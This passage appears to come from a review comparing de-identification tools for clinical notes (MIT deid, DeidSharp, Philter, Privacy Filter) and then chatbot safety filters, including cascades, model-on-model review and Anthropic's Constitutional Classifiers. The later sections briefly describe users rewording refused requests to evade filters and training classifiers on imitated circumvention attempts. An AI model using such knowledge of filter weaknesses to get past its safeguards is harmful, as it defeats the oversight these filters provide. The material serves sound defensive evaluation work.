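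Rules handle new vocabulary less well. A hospital can export the names of its staff and patients, but no list covers every visitor, relative or misspelling. A prompted model doesn't need a list for most names, but every note costs money to process. At the Texas hospital, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $0.009 a note. That is negligible for one doctor's question but adds up to about $9,000 for every million notes in an archive. A small trained detector with varied surrogates is probably the better choice for an archive of millions of notes.

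The 227 identifiers that Palacios and colleagues added in their correction came from only 22 terms. A tool with an editable word list, such as MIT deid, could have masked them all once somebody had typed in those terms. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that only a prompt can cover unspecified local identifiers without retraining. The advantage of a prompt is that it can describe a type of identifier. A model told to mask building names can catch a building that opens next year, whereas someone would have to add that name to a word list. Such an instruction can also make the model mask harmless text, as it did in Texas, where precision fell by seven points before further instructions recovered two of them. A trained detector is the hardest to change, because it learned from old labels that treat "TCH" as ordinary text, and someone must correct those labels before new training can help.

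Every repair also depends on somebody noticing the fault. Hartman and colleagues found the missing record number by checking the output against labelled notes, and a hospital without labelled notes would not have known that a third of its identifiers were leaking. Even this check can't reveal identifiers that the annotators overlooked. In Texas, identifiers of this kind turned up when people read through a prompted model's apparent false alarms.

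## What experiments on combined systems found

A hospital can run more than one kind of detector on the same note. A pattern finds an email address even if the trained model's examples contained none, and a language model finds a pager number that fits no pattern. How much using both helps depends on how the system merges their findings and on whether the second detector has any information that the first lacks.

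### Six ways to combine detectors

| Design | How it works |
|---|---|
| Patterns as inputs | A trained model receives pattern and word-list matches as evidence and makes the decision |
| Division by type | Rules look for some types of identifier and a trained model looks for the rest |
| Union | The system masks everything that any detector marks |
| Stacking | A further trained model sees all the detectors' candidates and chooses which to accept |
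| Veto | A second detector reviews the first one's alarms and can cancel them |
| Cascade | A cheap detector screens everything and passes only suspicious text to a costly one |

*De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) includes a typical classifier that takes patterns as inputs, a conditional random field that uses the spelling patterns of each word and of the four words around it, along with any matches in word lists. Like the leading systems of 2006, it can reject a match when a pattern wrongly marks a measurement as a date, but it has to learn from labelled examples how much weight to give each pattern. A pattern for web addresses is therefore useless as an input if the training notes contain none, although it would work well as a rule on its own.

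With division by type, overall recall is the average of the recall on each type, weighted by how common the type is. Only one detector looks for each type, so nothing makes up for its misses. If the rules handle dates and overlook an odd one, it makes no difference that the trained model would have marked it. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* criticises the design for this inflexibility, and because developers usually divide the types by intuition. (The organisers of the 2006 competition ranked patterns as inputs first and division by type second, though on thin evidence.)

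### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose one detector finds 90% of identifiers and another finds 80%. If their misses are independent, the recall of the union is

Union recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

which here is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 98%. Independence is not guaranteed. If the second detector finds only things that the first one also finds, the union stays at 90%. If the two never miss the same identifier, it reaches 100%. Real pairs of detectors tend to fall short of the independent figure, because a misspelled name or an obscure abbreviation is hard for both.

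False alarms add up too. Suppose the notes contain 1,000 identifiers, and the first detector raises 100 false alarms and the second 400. The union finds 980 identifiers but may raise 500 false alarms. Its precision would then be 66%, well below the first detector's 90% and slightly below the second's 67%.

In a cascade, an identifier has to get past both stages to count as caught. Recall can therefore be no higher than that of the weaker stage, and if the misses are independent it is the product:

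Cascade recall = r₁ × r₂

With the same two detectors, this is 72%. A cascade saves money. If the second stage costs 100 times as much per message as the first, and the first passes on 2% of messages, the average cost is three times that of the first stage instead of 100 times. The first stage needs very high recall but can tolerate many false alarms. Cascades suit traffic in which the target is rare, and Anthropic uses one in Constitutional Classifiers++, its filter for chatbot conversations. They suit discharge summaries less well, since almost all of them contain identifiers and the first stage would pass nearly everything on.

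The same limit applies when a second detector can veto the first, because an identifier stays masked only if the first detector finds it and the second leaves the mask in place. A veto can therefore raise precision but never recall. If it wrongly removes a share v of the correct masks, recall falls from r to r × (1 − v).

### Stacking on the 2014 competition notes

*Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods* tested whether rules add anything to good trained models. It combined three detectors: the 43 learned rules described earlier, a conditional random field, and a neural network that processes each sentence in both directions. A further classifier then scored each candidate identifier based on which detectors had proposed it, whether it overlapped with another candidate, and its proposed type.

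| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 91.9% | 90.4% | 91.1% |
| Conditional random field | 97.6% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Neural network | 96.9% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| All three, stacked | 98.2% | 95.4% | 96.8% |
| Stacked without the conditional random field | | | 96.7% |
| Stacked without the rules | | | 96.4% |
| Stacked without the neural network | | | 96.1% |

The rules were the weakest detector, but removing them reduced performance more than removing the conditional random field did. A likely reason is that the neural network already had a conditional random field as its last layer and used the same features, so the separate one repeated many of its mistakes. The rules made different mistakes, so they gave the classifier information that the other detectors did not.

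The rules improved F1 by about a third of a point, or roughly 80 fewer errors on 11,462 identifiers. This was measured on a single test set, with no check on whether chance could explain it. The stack's advantage over the neural network alone came entirely from precision. It raised about 140 fewer false alarms but failed to match nearly 40 more identifiers. F2, which favours recall, was about 96% for both, so the stack would not have helped a hospital that cares mainly about leaks.

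The six published examples of rules correcting the trained models are consistent with this. In two, both models had mistaken a laboratory value for a date, as in "a CK of 1028". In three others, the neural network had found the identifier but mislabeled it, for instance by calling a zip code a record number. The rules prevented a leak in only one example, a relative's name after "family contact".

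These results provide little evidence about hand-written rules, because a program learned the rules from labelled notes. Only the starting patterns were written by hand. Adding those alone to the two trained models raised F1 from 96.42% to 96.46%, or about nine fewer errors. That difference is too small to support the conclusion in *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* that even a few good rules help. It also doesn't show that careful rules are useless, because the starting patterns were crude and the stack never included a detailed rule set like the one Dehghan's team wrote for the 2014 competition.

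### Rules that prepare the text

Hand-written rules made a much bigger difference in a system where they did not look for identifiers. Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDeID Pipeline for Unstructured Electronic Health Record Text Notes*, trained a transformer on Australian pathology reports that often lacked spaces. One report contained "39Sex", the patient's age followed by the next heading. Another had two record numbers joined by a comma, "12G00123,12N01234". As with "Dr.Smith" in the 2014 notes, the model could not mark the age without also marking the heading, or count the two numbers separately.

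The researchers wrote rules that split such strings before the transformer read them. On 700 test reports, recall under exact matching rose from 92.0% to 95.6%, and precision rose from 95.6% to 97.6%. Misses fell by nearly half, and unlike a union, the change produced fewer false alarms. The gains were almost as large under looser matching, so the rules did more than correct the boundaries of identifiers.

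Liu and colleagues found the faulty strings by studying the model's errors, and they expect other hospitals to need their own rules. Their system also applies patterns for dates, telephone numbers and web addresses after the transformer, but they did not measure what those patterns add.

### Patterns, a clinical model and a language model

Burkin published the most detailed recent test of a union in November 2026. It used 1,127 of the nursing notes on which MIT deid's developers had tuned their program, with 844 identifiers between them. DeidSharp ran three detectors on these notes:

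- patterns for items with a fixed format, such as dates, telephone numbers and record numbers;
- a clinical model, which is a transformer trained on the 2014 competition notes;
- Gemma 4, a general language model with 26 billion weights, running on one graphics card, with a prompt containing forty short fictional notes and their correct answers.

Burkin scored each detector alone and in combination, using partial matching.

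| Detectors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Clinical model | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Clinical model and language model | 98.7% | 57.1% |
| All three | 98.7% | 56.2% |
| Language model, plus only the places and organisations from the clinical model | 97.9% | 74.7% |

The union of the two models left 11 identifiers in the notes. If their misses had been independent, it would have found 99.4% of identifiers and left about five. The 37 identifiers that the language model missed were harder than average, so the clinical model found only about 70% of them, compared with 87% of all identifiers.

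Even so, the clinical model made up for the language model's weakness in finding places. Of the language model's 37 misses, 23 were places. The clinical model found 19 of those, but only about half of the other 14 misses. Burkin attributes the clinical model's success with places to its training on the 2014 notes, which have a separate label for hospitals.

Based on the figures in the table, adding the clinical model caught 26 more identifiers but raised roughly 500 more false alarms, or about 20 for each extra identifier. By the threshold rule given earlier, that is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the clinical model only for places and organisations is a better trade-off, with about nine false alarms for each extra identifier.

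Adding the patterns to the language model, which could already recognise ordinary dates and telephone numbers, did not measurably improve recall. Burkin kept them because they always give the same result for the same text, can match identifiers that the hospital already holds in a patient's record, and supply DeidSharp's final check for known identifiers. These are reasonable arguments, but his tests did not cover the record matching or the final check.

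The test was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. It showed no gain among 844 identifiers, but the true gain could be as high as about a third of a percentage point, or more than 3,000 identifiers per million. Nursing notes are also poorly suited to detecting such a gain, because they contain few telephone numbers and other identifiers in fixed formats.

Adding detectors could also cause more false alarms. Adding a list of names and places from the US census to the language model caught two or three more identifiers but lowered precision from 72% to 52%. In a version without the language model, Burkin first ran the clinical model with all the detectors in Microsoft's Presidio toolkit and got a precision of 4.9%, so about 19 in 20 alarms were false. Switching off three general-purpose detectors raised precision to 55% and lowered recall by two points.

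### Letting one detector cancel another's alarms

When a union has high recall but many false alarms, adding a veto seems sensible. Burkin tried this by showing the language model each candidate in the context of its note and asking which ones were not identifiers. The model was told to keep any it was unsure about. The results depended heavily on which alarms the model could cancel.

| What the language model could cancel | Recall before and after | Precision before and after |
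|---|---|---|
| Any alarm raised only by the clinical model | 99.1% → 97.9% | 50.8% → 69.5% |
| The same, except places and organisations | 99.1% → 98.8% | 50.8% → 62.7% |
| Its own findings | 95.7% → 71.1% | 84.2% → 87.5% |

The second version is useful because it gained 12 points of precision and lost two identifiers. The first lost about ten, including real names of hospitals and wards, which the clinical model was included to add.

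The last version performed badly because the model rejected about a quarter of the identifiers it had just correctly listed. A rough calculation from the percentages suggests that it lost about 208 identifiers while removing about 65 false alarms. Burkin concludes that a model is a poor judge of its own findings. He tested only one model and one form of question, so a stronger model might do better, but a hospital should measure the effect before adding such a step.

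Palacios and colleagues tried a gentler version with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 masked anything doubtful, then Claude Opus 4.8 compared the masked note with the original and restored obviously clinical details, such as drug names and test results. On the ten notes whose labels the researchers had corrected, the pair's average F1 over five runs was 90.6%, against 90.7% for Sonnet alone with the longest prompt. False alarms ranged from 116 to 327 between runs, depending on how much Opus restored. The best run reached 94.2%, well above any score Sonnet reached alone, but four of the five fell below Sonnet's average. The pair cost about six times as much per note.

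The researchers then added a checker that would send back any note in which it found at least four wrongly masked items. It never did, because there were only one to three such mistakes per note.

A veto can be a dictionary instead of a language model. One ensemble of transformers and hand-written rules, developed on Mayo Clinic notes, cancels an alarm if the flagged text appears in a dictionary of 460,000 medical terms. The dictionary lists phrases such as "Bruce protocol", a type of exercise test, and not "Bruce" alone, so that a patient called Bruce stays masked. Its developers also removed phrases that matched the hospitals' lists of patients and staff. On 15,716 notes from Duke University's health system, the dictionary raised precision from 97.1% to 98.2% and left recall unchanged.

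How well a medical dictionary protects clinical terms depends on what it contains. *Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) describes a Greek de-identifier that also uses one. On invented discharge notes, it kept 99.9% of diagnoses but altered 35 of the 177 medical terms that contain a person's name. Because it inserts surrogates instead of blanks, a reader may see a made-up surname where the name of a disease or procedure should be, with no sign that the text has changed.

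### A second detector needs different information

Palacios and colleagues tested 14 arrangements that used several passes or several models, and none beat a single pass on F1. They attribute this to the model receiving the whole note on the first pass, so that a second pass adds no new information.

Voting had a similar problem. When three runs of the same pair of models voted on each mask, the result was no better than a single run, because all three tended to mask the same harmless words. A vote between three different models raised recall from 98.1% for Sonnet alone to 98.6%, but lowered precision by about a point. If three detectors with 98% recall missed identifiers independently, a two-out-of-three vote would find 99.9% of them, so the models' misses clearly overlapped. About a fifth of the identifiers missed by at least one of the four best models were missed by all four, mostly partial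 dates and local names, whereas almost none would be if the misses were independent.

These results are biased towards the single pass, because its prompt already listed the kinds of local identifier that a second pass might otherwise have found. Every arrangement also combined only language models, so the experiment can't show what a hospital's own lists would have added.

The Greek system's final check shows that a second detector adds little if it isn't looking for what the first one misses. The main engine, which combines rules with trained models, removed 96.59% of the 7,937 identifiers in 500 notes, leaving 271. A separate set of rules then scanned the outgoing text for items with a recognisable shape, such as telephone numbers and postcodes, and flagged two of the 271. If a reviewer removed both, recall would rise to 96.61%.

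Only seven of the 271 were of a type the check looks for. Most of the others were vague dates or parts of the hospital's own letterhead. Of the seven, the check caught two telephone numbers and missed two postcodes and three street addresses. Both the check and the main engine missed the street addresses because they shared a rule that lacked the label preceding those addresses.

Rorris and colleagues left the engine's list of hospitals out of the check because they expected it to fail on the same names. A different list, containing the hospital's own name and address, could have helped, since the letterhead accounted for 197 of the 271 leftovers. The check was also more valuable than the count suggests, because both telephone numbers belonged to patients' relatives and were two of only three complete personal details that the engine had missed.

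The Mayo ensemble is the best evidence that local information helps. It had a recall of 99.5% and a precision of 97.9% on 10,000 Mayo notes, and 99% and 96% on the 2014 competition's test notes. The developers counted words and ignored mistakes about an identifier's type, so these figures are not comparable with the stacked system's 96.8%. They then tested the ensemble at Duke without retraining it. Adding lists of Duke's patients, staff and clinics raised recall from 98.9% to 99.6% with no loss of precision, so misses fell from about 11 per 1,000 identifiers to four. The equivalent lists made almost no difference on Mayo's own notes, presumably because the transformers had already learned the local names.

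Burkin's census list lowered precision by 20 points, while the Duke lists did not lower it. One difference is that Duke's developers deleted every entry that was common in a collection of 46 million scientific documents. This removed "Will", "Green" and "John", but the transformers find people called John anyway. The remaining entries were rare names such as "Ndu" and the names of local clinics, which the transformers were likely to miss and which seldom mean anything else. The census list mostly contained names the language model could already recognise, along with surnames that are also ordinary words.

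Some of the ensemble's developers have a financial stake in it. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the Duke notes are not public. The researchers also chose notes rich in identifiers, which makes high precision easier to reach.

### DeidSharp against other tools

Burkin finalized DeidSharp's settings, then compared it with other tools on notes he had set aside. These were 1,307 nursing notes with 889 identifiers and 494 discharge summaries with 29,023 identifiers. The Stanford/Penn de-identifier in the table is a trained clinical model, and OpenAI Privacy Filter is a trained model for finding personal data in general text.

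| Tool | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, all three detectors | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| DeidSharp without the clinical model | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| DeidSharp without the language model, with the census list | 88.3% | 43.0% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| MIT deid, with its local lists | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
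| Stanford/Penn | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

MIT deid, from 2008, was competitive with DeidSharp on the nursing notes. It missed 24 identifiers and the full version of DeidSharp missed 10, but the uncertainty range for the difference in recall starts at zero. DeidSharp without the clinical model had about the same recall as deid and raised fewer false alarms. Without the language model, DeidSharp still combined patterns, a census list and a trained model but did worse than deid on both measures, which suggests that combining mediocre detectors can work less well than using one well-developed set of rules.

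Philter masked at least part of nearly every identifier in the discharge summaries but removed about three times as much harmless text as DeidSharp. On the nursing notes, it made about 14 false detections for every correct one. Philter masks any text it can't recognise as safe, so the abbreviations and misspellings in nurses' notes probably explain many of these false detections.

OpenAI Privacy Filter found less than a third of the identifiers across the two collections, though it did much better on short typed queries. This is likely because clinical notes contain many details, such as the date of an operation or the name of a ward, that a general filter would not usually treat as private. Its precision on the discharge summaries was high, so someone who did not also measure recall could wrongly conclude that it worked well.

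Most tools had far higher precision on the discharge summaries than on the nursing notes, but that does not necessarily mean they removed a smaller share of the harmless text. The full version of DeidSharp removed 0.8% of the harmless text in the summaries and 0.6% in the nursing notes. Its precision was still 96% on the summaries and 54% on the nursing notes, because the summaries averaged 59 identifiers each and the nursing notes fewer than one.

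DeidSharp's lead on the discharge summaries should be treated with caution, because Burkin had to create the identifiers in them. The hospital's public release has a blank in place of each original identifier. He wrote rules to infer from the context what kind of identifier each blank had contained, then filled it with an invented one. Where the context was unclear to the rules, he inserted a first name or a surname, after checking a sample of 100 such blanks and judging that all had held names. These names make up 44% of the identifiers. Stanford/Penn found 41% of them and the full version of DeidSharp found 89%, while both found more than 99% of the other identifiers. Almost all of the 21-point gap in recall therefore comes from how he filled the unclear blanks. Similarly, much of DeidSharp's lead over deid comes from fictional hospitals and towns that are not on deid's lists.

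The nursing notes have real surrounding text but also contain surrogates, and their labels favour deid because its developers used a prototype of the program to help create the gold standard. If both the prototype and the human annotators overlooked an identifier, it would count as a false positive for any newer tool that found it, and deid would not be penalised for missing it. deid's local lists also came partly from these notes. DeidSharp had an advantage too, because the fictional examples in its prompt imitate misses from the other half of the collection. The remaining tools ran without adjustment, and Stanford/Penn ran without the rule-based component that its developers pair with it.

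Burkin was also testing his own tool, working alone with an AI coding assistant. Before the final run, he wrote down four predictions about matching or beating Stanford/Penn, and all four held. But he had already seen earlier results on the same notes, and he says the predictions were mainly a check against the software getting worse. Both collections of notes come from a single Boston hospital. He has published the code, the prompts and a log of failed designs, so a hospital with a suitable graphics card can run the same comparison on its own notes.

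## Experiments on filters around language models

Some of the hospital findings are a poor guide to filtering a chatbot. The experiments described so far used notes that clinicians had written for one another. A chatbot filter screens text that anyone may have typed, and it is often meant to detect requests or answers that could help someone do harm.

### How prompts differ from clinical notes

US law lists the types of identifier that a hospital must remove, but there is no equivalent list of harmful intentions. A question about the fatal dose of a common drug could come from a nurse or from someone who means to hurt a relative. The strongest finding in favour of rules, that they work well on items with a fixed format, therefore applies less well here. An AI company also has to write its own definition of harm, so anything it screens for can raise the problem that Texas Children's Hospital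 had with building names, which nobody had set the detectors to find.

Some chatbot users reword a refused request and try again, whereas nurses don't disguise patients' names to get them past a filter. Determined users find gaps in both hand-written and trained filters. Recall on one batch of hospital notes predicts recall on similar notes fairly well, but recall on a fixed set of harmful prompts probably overestimates how well a filter will catch prompts from people who adapt. This also weakens the argument that rules are better because they are predictable, since outsiders can also learn how a predictable filter behaves.

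Harmful requests are much rarer than identifiers in discharge summaries, so precision measured on those summaries is almost no guide to precision in a chatbot, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Their rarity also makes real examples hard to collect. At the rate in the Google study of customisation, an annotator would find 1,000 names in about 125 discharge summaries. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the annotator would have to read about ten million messages to find 1,000 harmful ones.

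A false alarm in a note usually hides a word, but in a chatbot it can block a whole request. Adding the clinical model to DeidSharp produced about 20 false alarms for each extra identifier caught, which a hospital might accept. An AI company might refuse 20 harmless requests to stop one more request about chemical weapons, but probably not to stop one more insult. The case for masking everything that any detector marks is therefore stronger than the case for blocking every chatbot request that any detector marks.

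The findings on unfamiliar text should carry over better, because a trained detector depends on its examples whether they show names or threats.

### Identifiers in typed questions

The medical evidence is most relevant to chatbot filters that look for identifiers. In *ASQ-PHI*, Weatherhead, Golovko and McCaffrey (2026) built a public test for such filters. They considered a hospital whose contract lets a chatbot company handle patient data. The chatbot may need to search the web, and the search company often has no such contract, so a filter must remove identifiers from each query before the chatbot sends it.

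OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all 1,051 queries in the test and labelled the identifiers in them. Of these queries, 832 contain between one and five identifiers each, 2,973 in total. The other 219 are similar but contain no identifiers, so they test whether a tool masks harmless text. Three experts each checked 100 records. They judged 96% of the queries clinically plausible and 98% of the labels correct.

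Burkin ran DeidSharp and five other tools on the queries. One of them, GLiNER, is a trained model that looks for whatever types of item the user names in plain words. The middle column gives the share of identifier characters that each tool covered.

| Tool | Recall | Characters covered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT deid, with its local lists (rules) | 85.9% | 68.5% | 94.7% |
| Philter (rules) | 96.7% | 70.7% | 93.6% |
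| Stanford/Penn (trained on clinical text) | 99.7% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| GLiNER (trained on general text) | 99.2% | 99.0% | 70.7% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter (trained on general text) | 70.2% | 64.6% | 96.7% |
| DeidSharp, all three detectors | 99.7% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| DeidSharp without the clinical model | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.6% |

The trained clinical model missed 10 identifiers, Philter 97, deid 421 and Privacy Filter 887. Philter's recall makes it look better than it is, because it removed at least part of nearly every identifier but left almost a third of their characters readable. GLiNER removed 13% of the text that identified nobody, which could easily ruin a search query. DeidSharp's figures are slightly too favorable, because Burkin consulted these queries throughout its development.

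A second team found similar results for Philter and Privacy Filter. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification*, ran seven systems on the queries and used rules to extend incomplete marks before scoring. Philter covered 70.9% of the identifiers' characters and Privacy Filter covered 63.5%. The team's own model, trained entirely on synthetic English notes, covered 98.9%.

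That model also appeared to remove 6.2% of the harmless text. Most of this text was ages under 90, which the model masks but the benchmark, following Safe Harbor, leaves unmarked. When the researchers excluded those ages, the figure fell to 0.9%.

### Why synthetic queries are a weak test

Burkin observes that the tools differ less on these queries than on clinical notes. On the queries, GLiNER and Stanford/Penn are within half a point of each other on recall. On the nursing notes, GLiNER found 77% of identifiers and Stanford/Penn found 96%. On the discharge summaries, they found 62% and 74%. A hospital that tested the tools only on the queries would miss these larger gaps.

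One reason is that a single model wrote every query from one set of instructions, so the names and numbers probably take the forms that model most often produces. The same model also labeled the identifiers. If it left a building name unlabeled, the test would not count a filter's failure to catch that name, unless a reviewer noticed the missing label. Each query is also a single line, without the pasted templates and headers that cause trouble in hospital notes. Weatherhead and colleagues acknowledge that the phrasing reflects the model's biases and advise hospitals to test on their own text as well.

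However, synthetic text is easier for only some kinds of detector. Hellemans and colleagues trained two copies of a Dutch model, one on 4,470 real hospital notes and the other on 6,493 synthetic ones. They tested both on synthetic notes, notes from the same hospital and notes from a general practice. The table gives the share of identifying characters that each detector found. DEDUCE is a rule-based tool written for another Dutch-language hospital.

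| Detector | Synthetic notes | Hospital notes | General-practice notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on synthetic notes | 99.8% | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Trained on hospital notes | 96.6% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| DEDUCE (rules) | 45.9% | 75.9% | 57.2% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 58.9% | 72.1% | 66.9% |

Each trained model did best on the kind of text it was trained on. The rules did far worse on the synthetic notes than on either real set, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately varied the formats. A synthetic test can therefore exaggerate a trained detector's lead over rules, especially if the detector was trained on text from the same generator.

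Synthetic training still worked surprisingly well. On the general-practice notes, the model trained only on synthetic notes beat the one trained on thousands of real notes by about three points. Its performance also varied less when the researchers changed the format of names and dates. Hellemans and colleagues suggest that a model trained on real notes from one hospital learns that hospital's habits along with the task. There were only 100 general-practice notes, all labelled by one physician, so the lead needs confirming on other data.

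### What OpenAI built Privacy Filter to find

Privacy Filter had low recall on medical text, and two rule-based tools found more identifiers than it did on the synthetic queries. OpenAI introduced Privacy Filter as an improvement on pattern-matching tools, which the company says "often miss more subtle personal information and struggle with context".

Privacy Filter is a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, of which it uses about 50 million for any one word, according to its model card (OpenAI, 2026). It can run on a laptop. It labels a whole text in one pass and then chooses the best valid sequence of tags, much as a conditional random field does. Users can adjust this last step to favour recall or precision.

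The model looks for eight types of information: private people, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Its policy is narrower than Safe Harbor. It marks a date only if the date identifies a private person, as a date of birth does, and it often leaves context unmarked if it has no strong link to a person. It also has no category for hospital or ward names. These gaps support the earlier explanation that many of its misses on medical text come from a difference in policy.

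To change Privacy Filter's policy, users have to retrain it on new examples, whereas they could change a prompted model's policy with an instruction. Retraining seems to take few examples. OpenAI tested this on SPY, a synthetic collection of medical and legal questions that counts only the questioner's own details as private. Privacy Filter's F1 was 55% before retraining, partly because it also marked other people's details. Training on 1% of the available examples raised F1 to 88%, and training on 10% raised it to 96%.

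OpenAI also measured how much the model relies on nearby clues. It generated three sets of short English examples. The first had about 1,200 examples with a clue before the identifier, such as "This is my home landline number". The second was about the same size and had the clue after the identifier, and the third had no clue.

| Recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86% | 71% | 58% |
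| Telephone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |

Short prompts often lack such clues, so this is a weakness in a chatbot filter. Running a few patterns alongside the model would probably catch many of the telephone numbers and dates it misses, but would also mask some harmless numbers.

OpenAI reports 98% recall for the model on a general benchmark of invented personal data, far above the 70% on clinical queries and the 29% that Burkin measured on discharge summaries. OpenAI does not present the model as a medical de-identifier. In the documentation, it describes the model as one component of a larger privacy system, says it does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance, and advises human review and local testing for medical text.

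### Word-based filters on identifiers and on intent

In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026), both at Google Cloud, tested lightweight word-based filters against larger models on both identifiers and harmful requests. For the identifier test, they used the 832 ASQ-PHI queries that contain at least one identifier and had a Gemini model write a harmless query of similar length for each. In the original data, queries with identifiers averaged 157 characters and the others 130, so a filter could have guessed partly from length. Each filter had to decide only whether a query contained an identifier.

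Gemini rewrote each of the 1,800 harmful requests in MedSafetyBench, a public collection based on medical ethics, and added a legitimate request about the same condition. Such pairs can be difficult to tell apart because most of the words may be the same. In an invented example, "How should I record that a patient declined a transfusion?" is a normal question, while "How should I make it look as if a patient declined a transfusion?" is a request for help with a false record.

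The researchers then made a harder version in which neither request in a pair could use giveaway words such as "not", "fake" or "safely". The table gives accuracy. Guessing would score 50% on each set because half of its requests are harmless.

| Filter | Identifiers | Harmful requests | Harmful requests without giveaway words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 98.5% | | |
| Trained word counts | 99.7% | 76.9% | 68.4% |
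| BGE-Large, general-purpose version | 99.6% | 88.4% | 80.1% |
| BGE-Large, trained further on this task | | 92.6% | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (prompted) | 99.6% | 93.6% | 89.5% |

The word-count model learns a weight for each word and short phrase and adds up the weights of those it finds. BGE-Large is a transformer with 335 million parameters. In its general-purpose version, only a simple final step was trained on these examples.

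The patterns took about a twentieth of a millisecond per query and Gemini about a second, so it would make little sense to pay for Gemini to flag identifiers like these. The patterns raised one false alarm and missed about 24 of the 832 queries. That is a good result, but flagging a query is much easier than cleaning it, because a filter that blocks the whole query has to find only one identifier, and these queries contain between three and four on average. If a filter catches each identifier with a probability of 65%, it will flag about 98% of queries that contain four, but find all four in only about 18% of them.

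The word-count model's 99.7% may also be misleading because GPT-4o appears to have written the queries with identifiers and Gemini the ones without. The word-count model could therefore have learned to recognise the two language models' styles as well as the identifiers.

Word counts did much worse on harmful requests. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, they caught 43%, compared with 79% for the general-purpose version of BGE-Large. Gemini caught 93% with 6% false alarms. Removing the giveaway words made every model in the comparison do worse. The published accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that the share Gemini caught fell to about 82%.

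Broyde and Joshi did not test hand-written patterns on harmful requests, so their results do not directly compare a keyword list with a trained guard. But a keyword list is roughly a word-count model with weights guessed by a person. It would probably have done no better than the trained word-count model, which learned what words to use from thousands of examples.

### When one model reviews another

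Broyde and Joshi also wrote a policy for an assistant at an imaginary clinic. The assistant must not reveal identifiers, diagnose or prescribe, use language above a fifth-grade reading level, or agree with insults about the clinic. They generated 1,000 texts, half of which broke one of these rules. After further training, BGE-Large judged 98.9% of the texts correctly and took 39 milliseconds per text. Gemini judged 99.2% correctly but took 569 milliseconds. Most of BGE-Large's misses were texts above the reading level, and it did slightly better than Gemini on diagnoses and prescriptions.

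BGE-Large and Gemini never made a mistake on the same text, but running them in sequence was worse than using either alone. BGE-Large missed nine violations and Gemini missed seven. When BGE-Large screened every text and passed its alarms to Gemini for a final decision, the system missed all 16 of these, because it stopped a violation only if both models flagged it.

A different arrangement avoided most of this loss. BGE-Large cleared texts it scored below 0.2, blocked those above 0.8 and sent the rest, 1.9% of the texts, to Gemini. The combination missed three violations and raised no false alarms.

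All these scores may be somewhat too high. One Gemini model wrote the texts and another judged them, so both may have applied the same definition of a violation. BGE-Large was probably trained and tested on texts from the same 50 clinical scenarios. Because half the texts were violations, the test does not measure how often the system would use Gemini in ordinary traffic.

### Turning a written policy into training data

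A trained filter needs examples of what to block, and a company can't easily collect millions of messages to find them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for which Anthropic generated the examples from a written policy. This policy, called a constitution, lists permitted and restricted types of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but obtaining restricted chemicals is not. The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one because it gives the classifier harmless examples close to the boundary with restricted content, which reduces needless refusals.

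A language model that Anthropic had not trained to refuse wrote requests covering every category, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed examples in which the first model had refused anyway. Anthropic then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by imitating known ways of getting around filters. It also added harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers would train on ordinary text.

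These examples trained two classifiers, both of which were themselves language models. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and gives a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. To make this work, training penalises a wrong score at every point in the answer:

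Loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σₜ (error of pₜ against y)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the classifier's probability of harm after t tokens. The first term, weighted by λ, maintains the classifier's ability to handle ordinary language. The second term trains the classifier to recognise a harmful answer before it is complete.

As with a prompt, people can read the policy but not the judgement the model has learned. Changing the policy requires generating new examples and retraining, which editing a prompt does not. Anthropic changed the policy between its prototype and the 2025 version, but it also changed the underlying model, so the results don't show how well changing the policy alone works.

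The 2025 version blocked more than 95% of 10,000 synthetic attempts to obtain forbidden answers, while the chatbot alone refused 14%. It needed 23.7% more computing power than the chatbot alone and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, adds that this increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase amounts to about 19 conversations in that sample, so the true increase could have been anywhere from negligible to roughly double the measured one.

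### Judging an answer in context

An output classifier that isn't given the question will sometimes misjudge the answer. "Yes, double the amount" may be cooking advice or encouragement to take an overdose. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. They then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed.

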